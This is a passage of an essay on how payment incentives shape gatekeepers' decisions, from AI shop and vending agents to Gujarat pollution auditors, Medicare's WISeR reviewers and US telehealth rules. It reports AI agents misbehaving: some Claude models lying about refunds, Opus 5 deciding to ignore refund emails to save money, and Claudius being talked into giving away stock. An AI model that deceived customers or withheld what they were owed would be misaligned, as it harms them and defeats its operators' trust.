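The company then added a second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. Cash gave Claudius goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%.

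After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

A refund costs a shop more than a discount because the shop gives up the whole price. If everything in a shop costs $10, granting 100 discounts of 20% and 10 full refunds in a month costs it $300. If discounts then fall by 80% to 20 and refunds triple to 30, the total rises to $340. A manager who tracked only discounts would see a great improvement even though the shop was giving away more money.

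Anthropic didn't publish the counts needed to check whether this happened. Some of the refunds may have been for goods that never arrived, and the business was expanding to more locations, which would produce more refunds at any threshold for granting them. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

The company's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. A reviewer can catch only the mistakes that it wouldn't have made itself. If two agents each approve 30% of unjustified requests and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. But if the reviewer shares the first agent's opinion in four cases out of five and judges the fifth independently, about 26% get through, which is only slightly fewer than with one agent.

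In one of the shop's near misses, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw anything wrong, and Cash called the idea "brilliant". Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash canceled the plan. The review needed someone who knew something both agents had missed.

Cash was also at a disadvantage because the requests it reviewed came from Claudius, which tended to side with customers and asked for leniency on their behalf. A reviewer that saw only the order, the payment and the store's policy might have been harder to persuade, even if it ran on the same model. The two agents were also poor at keeping each other on task. Staff sometimes found that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

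Fixed procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic's prompts made Claudius check costs and delivery times with its research tools before it quoted a price. Prices were higher and waits were longer, but both were more realistic. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Part of the improvement may have come from the customers. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so the agent faced fewer of the requests it handled badly. Claudius also got newer models, better tools and new prompts in the same period, so it isn't possible to say how much each change contributed.

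### Later tests

Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions of the shop after the office pranks slowed down. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. The journalists were trying to break it, and most shoppers wouldn't try that hard. But a large retailer's refund agent will deal with some people who do, and they will have money to gain.

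Later accounts are more favorable. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run the office vending machine much better than its agent now does. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick a newer agent called Vendo. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter of authorization on hotel letterhead.

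Claudius had also refused sensitive orders from the start, so these refusals are weak evidence about whether Vendo would hold firm on price. Neither Petersson nor Fortune gave figures for discounts or refunds. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes how Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who had offered to make a video in exchange for a discount. This may have been sensible marketing or the earlier habit of giving in to customers.

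The sums in the real shops have been small. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven machines had a little over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A company would presumably be less tolerant of an agent that gave away goods on a larger scale.

In simulations, recent models have made the opposite mistake of refunding too little. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In a related version where several models compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

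Opus 5 gained very little by wrongly refusing customers refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds. If that total covers the same six runs, it comes to about $109 a run, or roughly 1% of the $9,619 that the model averages when it plays alone.

Claude models have differed in how they handle refunds. Inc. reported that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, and in one case offered a customer $3.50 and then reconsidered. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had also lied about paying refunds, but that Opus 4.8 did not. Opus 5 paid almost nothing in refunds. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 still refused refunds and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them. A retailer that always used the latest Claude Opus model could have seen its treatment of refunds change more than once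 in 2026, even if its policy stayed the same.

Claudius and these later models all had instructions to make money, so the goal alone doesn't explain why Claudius was too generous and the others too strict. The later models may have learned to pursue a stated goal more single-mindedly. They also dealt with simulated customers, whereas Claudius had real people pleading with it. Running one current model in both settings would help separate these explanations.

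### Fees for each resolved case

Anthropic ran the agent and also bore the shop's losses. In commercial customer service, one company usually runs the agent and another pays for the refunds. When a retailer uses Intercom's agent Fin, for example, Intercom runs the agent and charges $0.99 per resolved case, while the retailer pays for the refunds.

Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, but also if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Someone who leaves may have got what they needed. They may also have given up, or gone to phone the store instead. The fee is the same:

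| How the conversation ends | Intercom earns | Effect on the retailer | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin grants the refund | $0.99 | Pays the refund | Gets the money |
| Fin refuses and the customer accepts | $0.99 | Keeps the money | Gets nothing |
| Fin refuses and the customer gives up | $0.99 | Keeps the money, may lose the customer | Gets nothing |
| Fin passes the case to a human | Nothing | Pays for staff time | Waits for a decision |

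If refused customers tend to ask for a human, the vendor earns more under this fee when the agent grants refunds. Suppose that 1,000 people a month request a $40 refund that the retailer doesn't owe them. If the agent grants every request and 95% of the conversations count as resolved, the vendor earns about $940. If the agent refuses every request and 30% of the customers insist on a human, the vendor earns $693. Granting the refunds therefore earns the vendor about $250 more a month and costs the retailer $40,000.

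But the vendor could earn as much by discouraging customers as by granting every refund. If the agent refused refunds, kept suggesting help articles and made the human option hard to find, most of the 30% might leave. If only 5% still reached a human, the vendor would earn the same $940 and the retailer would pay no refunds. The same tactics would also discourage customers who were owed a refund.

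Discouragement seems the greater of the two risks. A retailer has a strong reason to object to $40,000 of unjustified refunds, and it can cap refunds, as Fin's example workflow does with its $100 limit. It has much less reason to object when refund costs fall. The vendor and the retailer can both benefit, at least for a while, from an agent that makes customers give up on refunds.

Retailers have some reasons to resist, because they pay $0.99 for each customer who gives up and may lose that customer's future business. Intercom already reports confirmed resolutions for Apex 2.0, and charging only for those would remove the reward for making people leave. But it would strengthen the incentive to grant refunds, because customers who have just received money are more likely to say that the agent helped.

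A vendor could instead have a second model read each abandoned conversation and judge whether the problem was solved. Seymour Cash's record is a reason to use a different model from the agent's, preferably one chosen by a company with no stake in the fee.

None of this establishes that Fin or any rival agent grants too many refunds or drives customers away. Settling that would require figures that do not appear to be public: how many refund requests the agents approved, how many of those approvals were correct, and how many customers who left still had a problem. There is also no good comparison of refund decisions before and after a retailer switched from a flat fee to a fee per resolution.

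Researchers could send the same agent matched refund requests under each type of fee. Without an experiment, retailers could still learn a good deal by contacting a random sample of customers a week after an assumed resolution and checking whether they had phoned the store, disputed the charge with their bank or stopped buying.

### Who loses money, and how soon they notice

Anthropic paid for Claudius's mistakes and could see their effect on the shop's balance. It identified the problem within about a month and had largely fixed it by the end of the year. A telehealth company still collects its subscription fee when a prescription does harm, and it may never learn of the harm.

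A retailer that uses a refund agent will see a jump in total refunds in its accounts within weeks, but the accounts won't show which refunds were unjustified. Someone has to inspect the returned goods or review the conversation to find out. By then the vendor has already collected its $0.99, and it loses money only if the retailer complains or cancels.

Retailers take longer to notice wrongful refusals. The customer bears the loss at first and may decide that $40 isn't worth another hour of arguing. The retailer loses business later, when that customer shops elsewhere without explaining why. Until then, a retailer that looks only at its refund total will mistake an overly strict agent for one that saves money.

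## Changing who pays the gatekeeper: pollution auditors and Medicare's AI reviewers

Cerebral, Done and Intercom each chose one way of earning money, so their records can't show what the same gatekeepers would have decided if they had been paid differently. Researchers made that comparison with auditors who check factories for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

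Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. A reading below the legal limit is in effect an approval, and if the reading is false, the pollution harms people who live nearby.

The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator could strip auditors of their certification for false reports, and no auditor could serve a factory for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left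 240 in the ordinary system and randomly moved 233 to a new one:

| | Ordinary system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A common pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees ($900), fixed |
| Rechecks | Little oversight | Independent teams repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
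| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged 24,000 were probably skipping some measurements and inventing the results.

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. When independent teams repeated the measurements, 59% of the factories exceeded it. The auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

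Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% in the experiment. These percentages are shares of all readings, including those that really were within the limit. Of the readings that were over the limit, auditors passed roughly two-thirds in the ordinary system and about one in seven in the experiment.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not hired it, so the possibility that more honest auditors volunteered for the new system doesn't explain the result.

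About six months after the last audits, factories in the experimental group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the ordinary group account for part of that gap, and limiting the influence of extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

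The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit, but usually did so, or cut off its utilities, when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behavior mainly where a bad report had consequences.

### Which part of the package worked

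Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the rechecks together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect and can't show that changing who pays would have been enough by itself.

The researchers argue that higher pay, rechecks and random assignment depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. A reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers if auditors had not been assigned at random. The extra income alone doesn't explain the auditors' honesty, because firms that worked under both systems had the same income whichever group of factories they were reporting on.

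Separate but weaker evidence supports the bonus. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the experimental group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. The researchers didn't randomize the bonus, so another change at the same time might explain the rise. Auditors in the experiment were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, so the bonus can't account for the whole improvement.

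The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. Both figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about the harm pollution does.

### Garages that compete for drivers

Drivers in New York State can also choose who inspects their cars. Private garages test emissions at a price the state sets, so a garage can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less for the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The test costs $11 or $27, but a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars in repairs.

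The researchers analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighborhood and year. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars fail, so with one more rival, a garage passes roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The average garage had 1.6 rivals, which implies about 40,000 extra passes over the four years.

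The study wasn't an experiment, so garages in crowded areas might differ in other ways. But the pattern appears where competition should matter and not elsewhere. Police departments, universities and utilities run garages that test only their own vehicles, and these did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which still had to find customers, were the most likely to become lenient in response to competition.

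Almost all the inspectors earned an hourly wage, so they gained nothing directly from passing a car. But Bennett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. Like Cerebral's clinicians, the inspectors could serve an owner's interest in keeping customers without earning a commission. A vendor that loses contracts when its AI agent refuses too many requests would be under the same pressure as these garages, and it could adjust all of the agent's decisions at once.

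### Medicare pays its reviewers for refusals

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is testing the opposite incentive. Its traditional plan has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating someone, but on January 1, 2026, it began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include steroid injections in the back, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some places, skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

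The program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress stops it. In each state, one technology company uses AI to help review the requests. A doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but the company will review the bill before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out what a company earns from a refusal:

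payment = average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare's existing contractors were already rejecting as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps the company from being paid for savings that predate the program. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed. For bills reviewed after treatment, CMS uses the amount the refusal saved instead of an average.

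If a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 and the discount is 10%, refusing it earns the company $450 with a top quality score and $405 with the lowest, while approving it earns the company nothing.

### Safeguards against wrongful refusal

A clinician must confirm every refusal, which protects patients from refusals made by AI alone. But the reviewing company supplies that clinician, much as Doctronic employs the doctors who check its agent in Utah. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

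The company also loses its payment if it approves the request on a resubmission within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. It bears the cost of every extra review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these terms encourage companies to get the first decision right.

How well it does so depends on how often doctors fight back. Let F be the payment for a refusal that stands, c the cost of another review, and q the share of wrongful refusals that doctors get reversed in time. If doctors contest only wrongful refusals, the company gains from approving when

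p > F / (q(F + c)).

With F at $450 and c at $100, the company's threshold is:

| Wrongful refusals that doctors get reversed (q) | Company's threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.91 |
| 85% | 0.96 |
| 80% | It gains by refusing every request |

The safeguard therefore works only if doctors get most wrongful refusals reversed. It protects patients least when their doctors are too busy to resubmit.

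The 120-day limit creates another gap, because CMS's guide counts a request made after the limit as new for payment purposes, even though CMS describes the system as one payment per patient for a given treatment. A company could apparently keep its payment for a wrongful refusal if the doctor waited five months to try again.

The quality multiplier is too small to offset much of this. A company that doubled its refusals from 1,000 to 2,000 and fell to the lowest quality score would earn $810,000 instead of $450,000. CMS's other powers are a stronger deterrent. It audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the program.

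Doctors with a good record can stop asking for approval. A reviewing company must exempt those who submitted at least ten requests in the assessment period and had at least 90% approved, and it may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests in Washington, sets its threshold at 80%, according to its *July WISeR Updates* (2026). An exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company earns nothing from refusing that doctor's requests, so Virtix gave up some possible income by choosing the lower threshold. It also saved the cost of reviewing requests that it would mostly have approved.

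### The first year of WISeR

Much of what is known about the program's performance comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records as showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. EFF released more than 800 further pages in October, according to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026).

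*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports the lawsuit's headline figures of 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials is hard to interpret without the number of requests. If the companies had decided 12,000 requests, they would have refused about half, but if they had decided 60,000, they would have refused about a tenth. Either rate could be appropriate if enough of the requests were unjustified.

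The evidence of delay is stronger. In a Washington State Hospital Association survey published by Senator Cantwell's office, hospitals said that approvals that once took about two weeks now took four to eight. The survey covered 16 hospitals, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure.

But CMS's letters to the companies support the complaints. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warnings to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Ohio's reviewer, Innovaccer, missed an extended deadline to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start and said the problems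 had not affected its clinical reviews.

The payment formula doesn't explain these delays well, because a company earns nothing from a request until it refuses it. A rushed launch seems a better explanation, though a company paid only for refusals has little financial reason to hurry an approval. The letter to Virtix is more relevant to the threshold. CMS told the company that doctors' complaints included "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the program's guidance. Those complaints are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that Virtix refused requests to make money.

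Figures on appeals would help most. In June, lawmakers asked CMS for the number of requests approved and refused in each state, the time each step took and the appeal rate, according to Representative DelBene's office (2026). TELCOR, which sells billing software, reported that the lawmakers wanted answers by July 15 and that CMS had released no comprehensive data. CMS does not appear to have published an appeal rate since. Even a low rate would be ambiguous, because it could mean that the refusals were sound or that doctors had given up.

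### The government's case and its critics

The government argues that Medicare's earlier threshold was too low. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they earn more by doing more, and CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. Some of the spending on the covered treatments looks hard to justify medically. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that skin substitutes cost Medicare $143 per person in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma, because of differences in both price and use. If many of these treatments were unnecessary, a careful reviewer with no stake in the decision would also refuse many requests.

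CMS also points to an earlier program that required advance approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance rides. According to the Federal Register (2025), the program caused no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though some patients were refused. This is good evidence that requiring advance approval need not harm patients, but much weaker evidence for WISeR's payment formula. Medicare's regular contractors handled the ambulance requests, and they are paid for the cost of their reviews and earn no share of the savings.

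Critics object to both the incentive and the paperwork. EFF argues that paying for denials makes AI more likely to deprive people of care they need. Yaver (2026) says in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the program delays critical care instead of reducing waste. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous."

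Hanson reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. In June, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the program, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

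### Whether thresholds follow the payer in both directions

Strong evidence shows that gatekeepers become more lenient when the people they judge choose and pay them. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose and pay them. In New York, garages were more lenient where drivers could easily go elsewhere.

The incentive to refuse requests is clear, but its effect is still unproven. Claude Opus 5 refused almost all refunds in a simulated business where refunds cost it money, which at least shows that an AI agent can be too strict when refusing saves it money. WISeR doesn't yet provide similar evidence about companies. Each state has only one reviewer, so a high refusal rate could come from how the company is paid, the company's methods or the state's doctors.

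CMS could distinguish these possibilities by sending a random half of each state's requests to its regular contractors, who don't share in the savings. Independent doctors would then recheck a sample from both halves. If the companies wrongly refused more requests than the contractors did, and wrongly approved about as many or fewer, their threshold would be higher. If the extra requests they refused were all ones the doctors also considered unjustified, the government would have been right about the earlier threshold.

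### A neutral payment for an AI gatekeeper

To make payment neutral, Medicare could start by paying the same fee for approvals and refusals. If a WISeR company refuses 20% of requests and earns $450 per refusal, it averages $90 per request. Medicare could pay $90 for every decision at the same total cost, and the company would no longer gain by refusing.

Under a fixed fee, though, the company keeps more money by doing less work. It could approve every request without reading it, which would also produce few complaints. The fee therefore has to cover the cost of a proper review, as it did in Gujarat, and someone has to check the work.

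The people who make requests also shouldn't choose the gatekeeper, nor should anyone who profits from the answer. A regulator or common pool could assign each request at random to one of several approved companies, which would also make their approval rates comparable. A telehealth company could then sell subscriptions but not run the agent that decides on its customers' prescriptions. WISeR already prevents doctors from shopping for a lenient reviewer, but Medicare selects the companies and benefits from refusals.

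Finally, the pool would pay for accuracy. Independent reviewers would recheck a random sample of both approvals and refusals without knowing what the agent decided. Suppose that the company loses a for each wrongful approval they find and b for each wrongful refusal. It then does best by approving whenever

p > a / (a + b).

This threshold has the same form as the one that serves the user. If a wrongful approval does nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, penalties of $90 for the first and $10 for the second give a threshold of 0.9. If the company has no other stake in the answer, neither the size of the fixed fee nor the share of decisions rechecked changes the threshold.

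If the company does have a financial stake in approvals, the rechecks have to be more frequent or the penalties larger. Suppose it still earns $5 from each approval through another part of its business. With 20% of decisions rechecked, as in Gujarat, its threshold falls to 0.65. Rechecking every decision would bring the threshold back only to 0.85, so removing the $5 is better than trying to outweigh it.

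The payment scheme also needs to avoid rewarding an AI agent for escalating too often or too rarely. If escalations earned nothing, the agent would guess in doubtful cases, and if they earned the full fee, it could escalate every difficult one. The pool could pay for an escalation but deduct the cost of a human's time when the reviewers find that the answer was obvious.

Medical decisions are harder to recheck than factory emissions because careful doctors can disagree about them. The pool could penalize only errors that two reviewers identify independently, and leave disputed cases out of the score.

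The reviewers also need to be checked. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who did the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The pool could rotate its reviewers and include some cases that a separate panel had already decided.

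## Rules on online prescribing and on paying for medical AI

Most rules on online prescribing limit who may prescribe, restrict what a company may tell its clinicians to do, or require prescribers to make certain checks first. These rules don't regulate the seller's income.

### The federal telemedicine rule

The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 is the main US law on prescribing controlled substances online. Congress named it after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had obtained from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The act generally requires clinicians to examine patients in person before prescribing such drugs online, but it let the DEA create a special registration that would exempt clinicians from this requirement.

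The DEA took 18 years to do so. In March 2020 it waived the in-person requirement because of the pandemic, and later extended the waiver four times, according to DEA (2026). Cerebral and Done built their stimulant businesses on the waiver.

DEA's permanent rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), requires clinicians to have a special registration to prescribe controlled substances to patients they have never examined in person. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Stimulants and other Schedule II drugs require an advanced registration. That registration is open to seven specialties, including psychiatry, pediatrics and neurology (Kuntz, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, 2026). Psychiatric nurse practitioners can also qualify if they have a certification in the specialty or an agreement with a registered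 physician. The pandemic waiver continues until August 15, and clinicians who apply by then can keep prescribing while they wait for a decision.

Before prescribing, the clinician must check the prescription databases of the patient's state, the clinician's state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where the clinician has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. These checks can catch patients who use several prescribers, as some of Cerebral's did, but not a patient who has one prescriber and doesn't have ADHD. The limit on specialties also wouldn't have stopped Done's clinical president, who was a psychiatrist.

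The reporting requirements look more useful. Pharmacies must start sending the DEA data on these prescriptions in January 2028. Under the agency's 2025 proposal, pharmacies would report each month how many of each prescriber's prescriptions they had filled and for how many patients. A single doctor with more than 6,500 stimulant patients, like Brody at Done, would stand out. A company that spread the same patients over 200 clinicians might not, because each would have about 33. Prescribers don't have to report their own totals until 2032.

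### The registration for companies that DEA dropped

The 2025 proposal would have covered the companies as well. Under DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025), a telehealth platform would have needed its own registration if it did any one of four things:

- advertised the prescribing of controlled substances;
- had a financial interest in the number or type of prescriptions;
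- influenced prescribing, for example with quotas or by considering prescribing rates when it hired or paid clinicians;
- controlled the prescriptions or medical records.

Cerebral's bonuses for supervisors and Done's prescription-based pay would both have met the third condition. The DEA cited the Done arrests when it explained why telemedicine needed safeguards.

Registration would not have banned any of these practices, but it would have required the platform to oversee its clinicians' prescribing and keep their contracts and any complaints for inspectors to read. The DEA could also have suspended or revoked the registration without first winning a criminal case. The fee would not have deterred anyone, since registering the company and all 50 states at $888 each would have cost about $45,000 every three years.

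Prescriptions would also have carried the platform's number. When pharmacies refused prescriptions from Done's affiliated practice, the company set up a second practice under another name. If those prescriptions had carried the platform's number, pharmacies could have blocked it, at least until the company registered a new one.

In the final rule, the DEA says it is no longer pursuing platform registration "at this time". It also dropped two restrictions on prescribing Schedule II drugs. One required the patient and prescriber to be in the same state, and the other let clinicians issue no more than half of their Schedule II prescriptions by telemedicine. Cardillo (2026), in *ATA ACTION APPLAUDS LANDMARK DEA FINAL RULE*, presents all three changes as victories for the telehealth lobby, which argued that such barriers would have forced clinicians to turn patients away.

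That is a good argument against the cap. The cap would have stopped a careful psychiatrist who worked only online from prescribing stimulants at all, but would barely have restricted a careless one with a busy office. The argument is weaker against platform registration, which set no limit on the number of patients. Registration could have reduced access mainly by requiring platforms to first get state authorization to dispense drugs, which some might have been unable to get.

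The lobby objects that the final rule still doesn't let primary care doctors prescribe Schedule II drugs, leaves the database checks open-ended, and gives pharmacists no guidance on which online prescriptions to distrust. On the other side, Kuntz notes that some public comments on the proposal raised concerns about overprescribing stimulants. The American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances* welcomed the final rule, as did an association of behavioral health insurers.

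### A fraud alert about pay by volume

The federal health inspector general had already warned clinicians about payment in July 2022. Its special fraud alert lists seven suspect features of telemedicine companies. Two concern which insurance programs the company bills. The others are:

- the company finds the patients through recruiters or advertisements for free or cheap products;
- the clinician has too little contact with the patient to judge what the patient needs;
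- the company pays by the volume of items ordered or prescribed;
- it offers only one product or class of products;
- it doesn't expect the clinician to follow up.

Done closely fits at least three of these: too little contact, pay based on prescriptions and no follow-up. It also offered few treatments other than stimulants. Cerebral fits the list much less well. It paid clinicians a small extra sum for each stimulant prescription, but it offered therapy and many kinds of drugs, and it scheduled follow-up visits. Its main methods were prescribing targets and emails asking clinicians to reconsider refusals, neither of which is on the list.

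The alert warns about existing law and creates no new offense. It rests mainly on the federal anti-kickback statute, which covers business paid for by federal health programs. Medicare and Medicaid paid for some of Done's pills, but a website that sells weight-loss drugs only for cash can usually stay outside the statute. Clinicians were also poorly placed to stop Done on their own, because the company could replace those who objected. Done kept operating for almost two years after the alert before its executives were arrested.

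### State bans on corporate control

Many US states prohibit companies from practicing medicine or controlling doctors' medical decisions. Companies usually work around the ban by having a doctor own the medical practice while a management company supplies the software, marketing, staff and billing for a fee. The contract often lets the management company choose who replaces the doctor as owner. At Done, Brody owned the medical practice on paper, but Ruthia He had final authority over how it treated patients.

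In 2025, Oregon passed one of the strictest laws against this arrangement. Senate Bill 951 generally prohibits management companies from owning a majority stake in the practices they manage. It also prohibits them from controlling clinical decisions indirectly, for example by setting clinicians' pay or limiting their time with patients. Existing management companies have until 2029 to comply.

These provisions describe much of what Done did. But the law exempts practices that operate only by telemedicine and have no physical location for patients in Oregon, so it probably would not have applied to Done or Cerebral. The exemption keeps remote care available in a largely rural state, but it leaves out the companies whose clinicians are easiest to monitor and replace.

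California's Senate Bill 351, in force since January 2026, has no such general exemption for telemedicine. It prohibits private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with doctors' judgment about tests and treatment, or deciding how many patients a doctor sees in a given time. The state's attorney general can enforce it in court. The law applies only to these investors, so a founder who sets the same rules without such an investor would have to be pursued under California's older, more general ban.

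Both laws protect a clinician's judgment from the company, so they work only if a clinician makes the decision. A company that uses an AI agent doesn't need to pressure anyone, because it can influence decisions through the agent's instructions. To cover AI, such a law would have to restrict those instructions or require someone outside the company to set the approval threshold.

### Access, and Britain's checks on patients' answers

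Strict rules can leave patients untreated, which is easy to overlook because patients who never get an appointment don't appear in prescribing records. Cerebral cited a federal estimate that more than a third of adults with diagnosed ADHD get no treatment. The DEA estimated that its 2025 proposal would save a net $7 million a year, with a range of $0.25 million to $36 million. That estimate counts items such as patients' time and travel, which are small compared with the value of treatment to someone who would otherwise go without.

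An in-person requirement screens people by distance, disability and free time, which have little to do with whether they need the drug. Suppose that it stops 200 patients at random. With the earlier figures of $1,000 for the benefit of an appropriate approval and $9,000 for the harm of a wrongful one, the result depends on who was asking:

| Share of requests that are appropriate | Effect of stopping 200 patients |
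|---|---|
| 97% | Patients lose $140,000 |
| 90% | No net effect |
| 80% | Patients gain $200,000 |

The same requirement can therefore hurt patients at a careful clinic and protect patients at a careless one. This calculation assumes that the in-person visit adds no information, but in a 2021 survey that the DEA cites, 75% of physicians felt that telemedicine limited their ability to tell whether patients were misusing prescription drugs or at risk of it. Quest, a diagnostics company, commissioned the survey, and the DEA acknowledges that such a company may prefer in-person care.

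Britain has tried to give prescribers better information without requiring every patient to travel. In February 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies there, tightened its guidance for online sellers. For higher-risk medicines, including those that people often misuse, prescribers should no longer rely on a questionnaire alone. For weight-loss drugs, they have to verify the patient's weight, height or body mass index independently, for example on a video call, in person or from medical records. The guidance also says customers shouldn't be able to choose a prescription drug and its quantity before a consultation. Some of the American companies that partner with drug makers allow this.

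A check of this kind would have caught the invented weight in the Yale test of American weight-loss sites, and it would probably have stopped the sale to the Ohio patient with a body mass index of 18.7. It would not have helped with the online testosterone sellers, who knew that the test patient's level was normal and offered him the hormone anyway. Better information helps a seller judge whether a request is appropriate, but the seller can still approve requests that it judges unlikely to be appropriate.

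"Independent" here means independent of the patient's answers, so the prescriber can still work for the pharmacy that sells the drug. Under a separate standard, incentives and targets must not compromise patients' safety or the professional judgment of staff, which would give inspectors a reason to object to prescribing targets like Cerebral's.

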